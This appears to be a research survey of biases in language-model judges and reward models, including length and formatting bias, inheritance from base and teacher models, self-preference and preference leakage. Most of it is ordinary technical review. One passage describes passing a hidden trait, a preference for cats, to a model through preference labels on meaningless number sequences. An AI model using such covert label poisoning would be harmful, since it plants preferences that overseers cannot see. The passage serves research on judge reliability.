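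Overall disagreement with people fell to 32.5% after the models were retrained on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people on lists and the new data overcorrected them.

Judges that are only prompted can exaggerate human tastes as well. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers in markdown (text with headings, bold type and lists) with the same content in plain prose. On 30 such pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was within 3 percentage points of the human average.

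More careful labelling won't necessarily help. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, points out that many of these effects reflect how people judge rather than labelling mistakes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that developers publish little about who labels most reward-model datasets, so it is also hard to find out whose tastes a judge has learned.

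### Labels from a stronger model

A judge trained on a stronger model's labels can learn that model's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by training the same 7B Mistral model twice on the same questions and answers, once with GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback and once with GPT-3.5's. They then used pairs from OffsetBias in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer, for example by going off topic or adding factual errors.

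The judge taught by GPT-4 picked the better answer in 18.2% of these pairs, and the judge taught by GPT-3.5 in 26.9%. With a second training set, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. The GPT-4-taught judge was more accurate on ordinary comparisons with human labels, so a developer who looked only at those would have chosen it. But the change of teacher accounts for only 6 to 9 points, and both judges scored far below 50%, so most of the failure must have another cause, perhaps the polish of GPT-4's bad answers or the weakness of a 7B base model.

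Liu and colleagues also trained the judges on only the examples where both teachers had given the same verdict, so that the training differed only in the written feedback. The gap was still 5 points with the first training set and 7 with the second, so the feedback evidently introduces bias. It is less clear whether the verdicts add to it, because removing the disputed ones narrowed the gap with the first training set and slightly widened it with the second. In the examples they examined, GPT-4's feedback praised citations and depth, and the judge trained on that feedback rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that missed the question.

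A judge's verdicts alone can pass on a trait in at least one artificial setting. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continue sequences of numbers. A second copy, the judge, was given a prompt saying that it loved cats. The researchers measured how much more probable the judge found each of five continuations with this prompt than with a neutral one. They labelled the continuation that gained most as better and the one that gained least as worse. After DPO on these labels, the first copy was asked for its favourite animal, and it gave "cat" a higher probability than a control model did. With the labels reversed, it gave "cat" a lower probability than the control did.

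The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. The labels were made by picking the two extremes of a probability difference, which gives a much purer signal than an ordinary judge's verdict on quality. The experiment shows that labels on meaningless numbers can transmit a trait, but how much is transmitted in normal judge training is unknown.

A student model may also be more biased than its teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studied model imitation in general and found that students often relied on misleading cues more than their teachers did. For judges, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that changing the teacher in the first stage of training changed how biased the judge was after the second stage, which was kept the same.

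A judge can also learn position bias from its teacher, since GPT-4's verdicts sometimes changed with the order of the answers. Swap augmentation can reduce this bias, but it doesn't reduce biases based on length or formatting, because swapping the answers changes neither.

The balance of approving and disapproving labels could also bias a judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge shown mostly approving examples had an acceptance rate 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people did, while mostly disapproving examples had no comparable effect. Those examples were in the prompt, so fine-tuning on a lopsided dataset might have a different effect.

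### The base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a judge inherits preferences from its base model. The researchers studied ten highly ranked open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They repeated this with 54 versions of the question, half about the worst thing ever.

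The scores were summarised using lists of words that psychologists sort into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). Asked about good things, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For bad things, the pattern reversed. The differences were around 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

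The ten reward models also differed in their training, so this comparison can't show that the base model was responsible. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before any reward training, and found the same split in the probabilities these models gave to the words. It was there in both the chat versions and the original pretrained ones. They also treated the difference between the two models as a reward in its own right:

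r(x, y) = β log [P_Llama(y | x) / P_Gemma(y | x)] + c(x)

Training Gemma on this reward would turn it into Llama. Here β sets the scale, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a question. When words that neither model was likely to use were discounted, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters.

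Finally, they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork preferences, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. But a Qwen-based reward model still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. An existing pair of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

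Only the base model changed in the controlled runs, so it must have caused the difference. But the runs used small models and one-word answers about values, and nobody has shown that a Gemma-based judge and a Llama-based judge would choose different candidate models because of this difference.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested more familiar biases in five reward models, three of which came from the same Skywork training pipeline but had different base models. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding those words before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, so a candidate model that admits uncertainty could lose to one that is confidently wrong. The reward models also favoured some positions in a list of options over others, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

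Their results allow a rough comparison of the effects of base model and training pipeline. In one test, the reward models chose a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label for an answer. The correlation between the chosen label and whether the model had judged correctly was 0.35 and 0.27 for the two Llama 3.1 8B models, which came from different developers, and 0.18 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model. This difference looks like an effect of the base model. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. Skywork's Llama and 8B Qwen models sided with the user 31% and 24% of the time, compared with 58% for the Allen Institute's Llama model, which suggests an effect of the training pipeline. With so few models, these results only weakly suggest that different biases have different sources.

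### LLMBar: when the worse answer looks better

LLMBar tests whether a judge picks the answer that follows the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, the other answer doesn't follow the instruction but looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. Huang and colleagues tested the four early fine-tuned judges on LLMBar, along with GPT-4 and a judge based on DeBERTa, the small model that doesn't generate text. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judged correctly.

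| LLMBar set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa | GPT-4 (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 42.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

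On the adversarial sets, the fine-tuned language-model judges scored 16.5–46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored 64–77%. A judge that scores below 50% must be responding to something that favors the wrong answer, which in these sets is its better presentation. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current judges may do much better.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the base models' original training, since a model that learns to write fluent, wordy text may also come to prefer it. In support, they point out that DeBERTa beat all four judges on every adversarial set. But learning to generate text can't be a sufficient explanation, because DeBERTa still scored below 50% on three of the four sets, and GPT-4, which also learned by predicting the next token, did best by a wide margin.

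The source of the labels doesn't explain the failure well either. The four judges' labels came from different sources (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and people), yet all four failed in much the same way. All four use a small base model from the LLaMA family and training data that wasn't designed to separate presentation from substance, and either could be the cause.

### Bias inside the judge

A judge that responds to presentation must represent it somewhere in its internal calculations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in the hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made versions that differed only in a surface cue, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 or GPT-2, a few extra phrases, or a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Seven general-purpose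 models scored every version from 1 to 10.

Unfavourable cues lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them. The average changes were −0.85 and +0.24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and −0.36 and +0.02 for GPT-4.1. Bad reviews had the largest effect on Llama. It's debatable whether that counts as bias, since real reviews would be some evidence of quality.

In three open models, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input, with and without the cue, and took the difference. They used only cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score. For each type of cue, these differences lay mostly along a few shared directions, around three to five in a late layer of Llama. The researchers took the main direction v and moved the hidden state h along it at one layer while the judge was working:

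h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, the judge scored a clean answer as if it contained the unfavourable cue. A negative α brought the score of an answer with the cue close to its original value. The experiment covered three types of unfavourable cue. A random direction of the same length changed the scores by less than a tenth as much, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. The direction for a different type of cue was 2 to 2.5 times less effective than the matching one but still far more effective than a random one, which suggests that the biases partly overlap.

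The same directions also helped predict when a judge would mark an answer down. On three benchmarks not used to find them, a simple predictor using them distinguished lowered scores from fair ones with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model given only the text reached 0.63.

Xu and colleagues claim only that moving along the direction is enough to produce or undo the bias; the judge may normally produce biased scores in some other way. They also tested each model at only one stage of its training, so their results don't show whether a bias came from pretraining or arose later.

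Fein and colleagues used similar directions to reduce biases in reward models. They found one direction each for length, uncertainty and position, and subtracted the final hidden state's component along each direction. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and reduced position bias in three of the models. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction made the reward models less likely to side with users even when the users were right.

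### Has length bias faded?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges they tested, and suggest that length has become much less of a practical concern. But in Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers in 100% of tests. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the 21 judges in the first paper, with a correlation of 0.010, so the difference between the two papers' results must come from their tests.

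Norman and colleagues used natural pairs, meaning answers that different models happened to write to the same MT-Bench question. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used controlled pairs with the same factual content, in which one answer had extra authoritative-sounding clauses that added nothing. A simple model of the judge shows why the two can disagree:

log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

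Here c is the length bias. In natural pairs, quality and length vary together. A judge with a length bias can show no correlation between length and verdict if the longer answers are slightly worse, and a judge without one will show a positive correlation if they are better. Collecting more natural pairs doesn't help, because any part of the preference for longer answers can be attributed to quality instead of c without changing the predicted verdicts. In a controlled pair the quality terms cancel, so the remaining preference measures c.

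The contrast is easy to see in Soumik's controlled pairs because all five of Soumik's judges also appear in Norman's study. In these pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no more information. Soumik's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Natural pairs: correlation of length and verdict (Norman) | Controlled pairs: preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
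|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The natural-pair correlations may also be too small to trust. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, even for judges that ignored length. All 21 values are about half that or less. The judges saw the same pairs, so the 21 values aren't independent, but part of the effect may have cancelled out in the calculation, for example if it combined both orders of each pair without reversing the length difference. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one grading prompt and one measure of length.

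Controlled pairs also have limits, since the result depends on the kind of text added. GPT-4o-mini favoured added clauses that sounded substantial but penalised obvious padding. A preference for longer answers is often reasonable. When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges chose the longer one 88–100% of the time.

How well length indicates quality depends on the dataset. On LLMBar's natural pairs, the longer answer was better 56% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini preferred it 55% of the time. On the adversarial Neighbor set, the longer answer was better in 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini preferred it in 40%. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found fewer of the best summaries there when they discounted length.

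Controlled tests suggest that length bias has faded in some judges and persists in others. Of the fifteen judges that Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for elaboration, with an estimated c of 1.78, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. The samples for the most capable models were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked close to neutral in their tests but not in Soumik's.

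Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. Fein and colleagues had a model stretch correct maths answers from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the stretched versions, but several newer ones marked them down so much that they more often preferred a short wrong answer. The developers of those newer models had chosen their training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

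## Why judges favour their own and related models' answers

A language model judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Judges can also favour answers from related models, such as those in the same developer's family or those trained on the judge's text. Most experiments on these biases use general models with a grading prompt. A fine-tuned judge rarely writes answers itself, so the most closely related models whose answers it might judge are its base model and the teacher model that supplied its labels.

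### Self-recognition and familiar text

Judges usually see answers without names attached, but they may favour their own because they recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed this explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

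The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but the scores still suggest a bias. If two models, A and B, applied the same standard, the probability that A prefers its own summary to B's and the probability that B prefers its own to A's would add up to 1. For each pair of models, the sum was more than 1.

To test whether recognising their own summaries makes models prefer them, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. A version's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried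 their own name. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The recognition and preference scores both come from a forced choice between the same two texts, so anything that makes a model choose its own text more confidently could raise both.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity:

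perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

In this formula, x is the prompt and T is the number of tokens in the answer. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. More predictable text has lower perplexity. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because they were generated from tokens the model rated as probable.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. The researchers defined self-preference as

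bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight models. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 comparisons (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 (42.5%) where they preferred the other answer, a difference of 52 percentage points. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so the comparisons its answer lost may have been unusually close, and a judge that had written neither answer might have shown a similar gap.

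Wataoka and colleagues then compared the judges with people at the same difference in perplexity. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship, at least for these small models from 2023. They couldn't test GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

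Later evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the cause. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference correlated more with self-recognition and answer length than with perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested M-Prometheus-14B, a fine-tuned judge, and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference as the judge's score minus a gold judgment, reports that both the style of the text and the judge's post-training data affect it. If a model identifies its own text by how predictable it is, recognition and familiarity could be the same thing in practice.

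### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

A more capable model might be expected to judge its own work more fairly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this on 20 models using pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. (Three human experts agreed with this classification on 79.8% of a set of deliberately close cases.)

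Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order. The researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the share in which it picked a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −23 points.

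Models that could identify the better answer were often still biased. Thirteen of the models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. A model's bias also had no clear relationship with the quality of its own answers.

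The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for style and length, although it was meant to. In a pair of answers by two other models, the choice of designated answer is arbitrary, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs in which the judge keeps its choice when the order is swapped. This corrects for verdicts that flip with the order but not for the judge's taste, so a judge that writes lists and prefers lists will still seem to favour itself. The judge's own model gains an advantage whether or not taste is the cause, but if it is, hiding who wrote each answer would not help.

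Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge pick separate winners for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. The reduction for LongCat was 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average.

### Earned and unearned self-preference

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this justified self-preference from the harmful kind by using tasks with checkable answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers looked at the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, so they always knew the right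 verdict.

Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer on the maths problems, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. Models that did better on a task also tended to judge answers to it more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three kinds of task.

But a high earned share doesn't prove that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has the correct answer on 95 of 100 such questions and always picks its own answer. Then 95% of its self-preference is earned, but it judges the other five questions incorrectly. Qwen2.5 72B came fairly close to always picking its own answer. When its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on maths questions and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. On both tasks, the stronger models made this error at a higher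 rate, though they had fewer wrong answers.

These errors may have little to do with authorship. A model that got a problem wrong the first time may make the same mistake when it grades the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

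They reran the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method exceeded this control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Guessing would produce much of this drop, because a judge that guesses picks a wrong answer half the time, whether the answer is its own or another model's.

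| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple choice | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The average combines very different results. About a third of the measured self-preference on multiple-choice questions remained for the two large models in the table, and none remained for the small one. On the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, which weakens the earlier evidence of self-preference on those datasets. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these results also depend on its judgment.

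This control suits model selection, where bias matters only if it differs between candidates, but it could miss some of that bias. If some of the replacement answers came from models related to the judge, the subtraction would also remove part of any preference the judge has for its whole model family.

The studies disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues, using the new control, found inconsistent effects, including an increase for Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first sometimes raised the bias slightly.

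### Preference leakage

A comparison that excludes the judge's own answers may still include answers from models trained on the judge's output. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, and then use the stronger one as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the student benefits from being judged by the model it learned from.

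In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, which gave three training sets. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on each set produced three students that differed only in which model had written their training data. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B in the same way produced three more. The experiment used the original pretrained versions of Mistral and Qwen because later training might already have included text from other language models. The three models that wrote the data then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

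The leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from both judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student only 36.8%, and so gave its own student 63.2%. The calculation has three steps:

1. GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95. Its own teacher's figure is higher by 9.15 / 45.95 = 19.9%.
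2. Gemini's student averages (63.2 + 44.9) / 2 = 54.05. Its own teacher's figure is higher by 9.15 / 54.05 = 16.9%.
3. The leakage score is the average of the two, 18.4%.

The score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates when the students are about evenly matched. That gap is 18.3 points here, and each judge picked its own student as the winner.

The table shows the average scores on the two benchmarks, including a follow-up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge.

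| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

As a pair, GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage. Either could still be biased, because the score depends only on how far the two judges disagree. Two judges with the same preferences would give the same verdicts and score zero, even if both overrated one student. Three people also compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against their judgments, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least, which fits the high scores of the pairs that include Gemini.

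Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the teacher and how the student learned, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Condition | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and teacher are the same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher was itself trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher was itself trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
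| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Student trained by DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Student only shown examples in its prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Leakage hardly fell when the judge's text passed through an intermediate model. It fell much more when the judge was a sibling of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging students of GPT-4o. It nearly disappeared when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges, but this may be because weaker judges' verdicts are noisier.

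The drop from 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning to 5.2% with DPO can't be attributed to the training method alone, because the training data also differed. In supervised fine-tuning, the student was trained on answers the teacher wrote. In the DPO test, it was trained on the teacher's choices between two existing answers that the teacher hadn't written.

The researchers varied the judge's share of the training text from 10% to 70% and filled the rest with human writing or other models' answers. Leakage rose with the judge's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

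These tests don't cover the most common case, in which a fine-tuned judge descends from the model that labelled its training data. In the experiment, the model that wrote the candidates' training data descended from the judge. Li and colleagues' definition covers both directions, but they tested only this one. A judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts may well favour candidates trained on GPT-4's answers, but this would need its own test.

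### What carries the preference

The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when shown one answer and 30% to 52% when shown two, where guessing would give 50%. But BERT, a small language model trained to sort the answers by student, was right 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. The teachers had evidently left traces in the students' writing, and judges can respond to such traces without being able to report where they come from. These results fit familiarity better than deliberate recognition as an explanation for the judges' bias.

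Style and formatting seem to cause much of the effect. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time while keeping the content. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For the students of Llama and Gemini, removing either reduced it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good.

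The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge, with LMArena, which ranks models by human votes. The GPT-4 version used as the judge ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. Three sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on GPT text, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher, on a list of about 40. The comparison doesn't show how far unrelated models moved. These differences are consistent with leakage but could easily be due to chance or another bias of the judge.

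To compare remedies, the researchers used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4 or a related model. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose the favoured model's answer than wrongly rejected it. A difference of zero would mean both errors were equally common.

| Remedy | Remaining error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
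| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made a large difference. It requires a separate set of similar cases, which it uses to estimate the judge's bias and adjust the new verdicts. Paraphrasing didn't help here, although removing style had nearly halved leakage for one pair of teachers. The two tests used different data and measures, and an ordinary paraphrase may keep more of the style than a rewrite designed to remove it.

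### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can be similar without one having learned from the other, for instance because both trained on much of the same web text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity by how often two models choose the same options on a multiple-choice test. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

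CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.6 on average, and every question has four options. They would both be right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and would make the same error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.053, so the expected agreement is 0.413. If their observed agreement is 0.60, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.32. CAPA is 0 for independent models and rises as the models' mistakes overlap more.

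Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models' similarity to the judges and their accuracy were measured on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models are also more similar to good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine judges.

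A judge's preference for related models can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This can happen even if the judge and the model it is judging write in completely different styles, so removing stylistic traces wouldn't prevent it. An answer key should help on questions that have one. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes an independent judge harder to find and limits the benefit of using a panel of different judges.

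### Using one model for both jobs

Researchers and practitioners give different advice about whether a model should judge its own output. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of every system under test, but warns that overlapping training data may still cause bias. AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), a practitioner's guide, argues that using one model for both jobs is usually fine, since the judges it recommends answer a narrow yes-or-no question, which is a different task from writing the output. The guide recommends measuring the judge's agreement with human labels on a held-out set, separately for good and bad outputs, and trying another model only if agreement is poor, because adding a new provider can take a lot of work.

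Narrow questions reduce self-preference but don't remove it. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude, on criteria that each answer either met or failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, which has simple checks such as whether an answer contains commas, all but one of the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The bias was much weaker than when the same kinds of model compared two answers directly. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to predict whether code would pass a test, the ratios were 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and 20 for GPT-5.

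GPT-5 was right in 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts, so its ratio is based on a small number of errors. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. When the researchers grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in every group that included GPT-5 failures, so difficulty explains only part of the ratio. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group.

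The study also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. There were no gold labels, so the study used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than the reference on a 100-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 more. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

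Judges showed little sign of leniency towards related models on HealthBench. GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points below the reference, and the two Claude models raised each other's scores by only about half a point. Pombal and colleagues do point to Google's Gemma judges, which overrated the smallest Gemma model. But four of the five Llama and Qwen judges overrated it by 3.2 to 4.9 points, about as much as the two larger Gemma judges (3.1 and 4.4 points), so this doesn't look like family preference.

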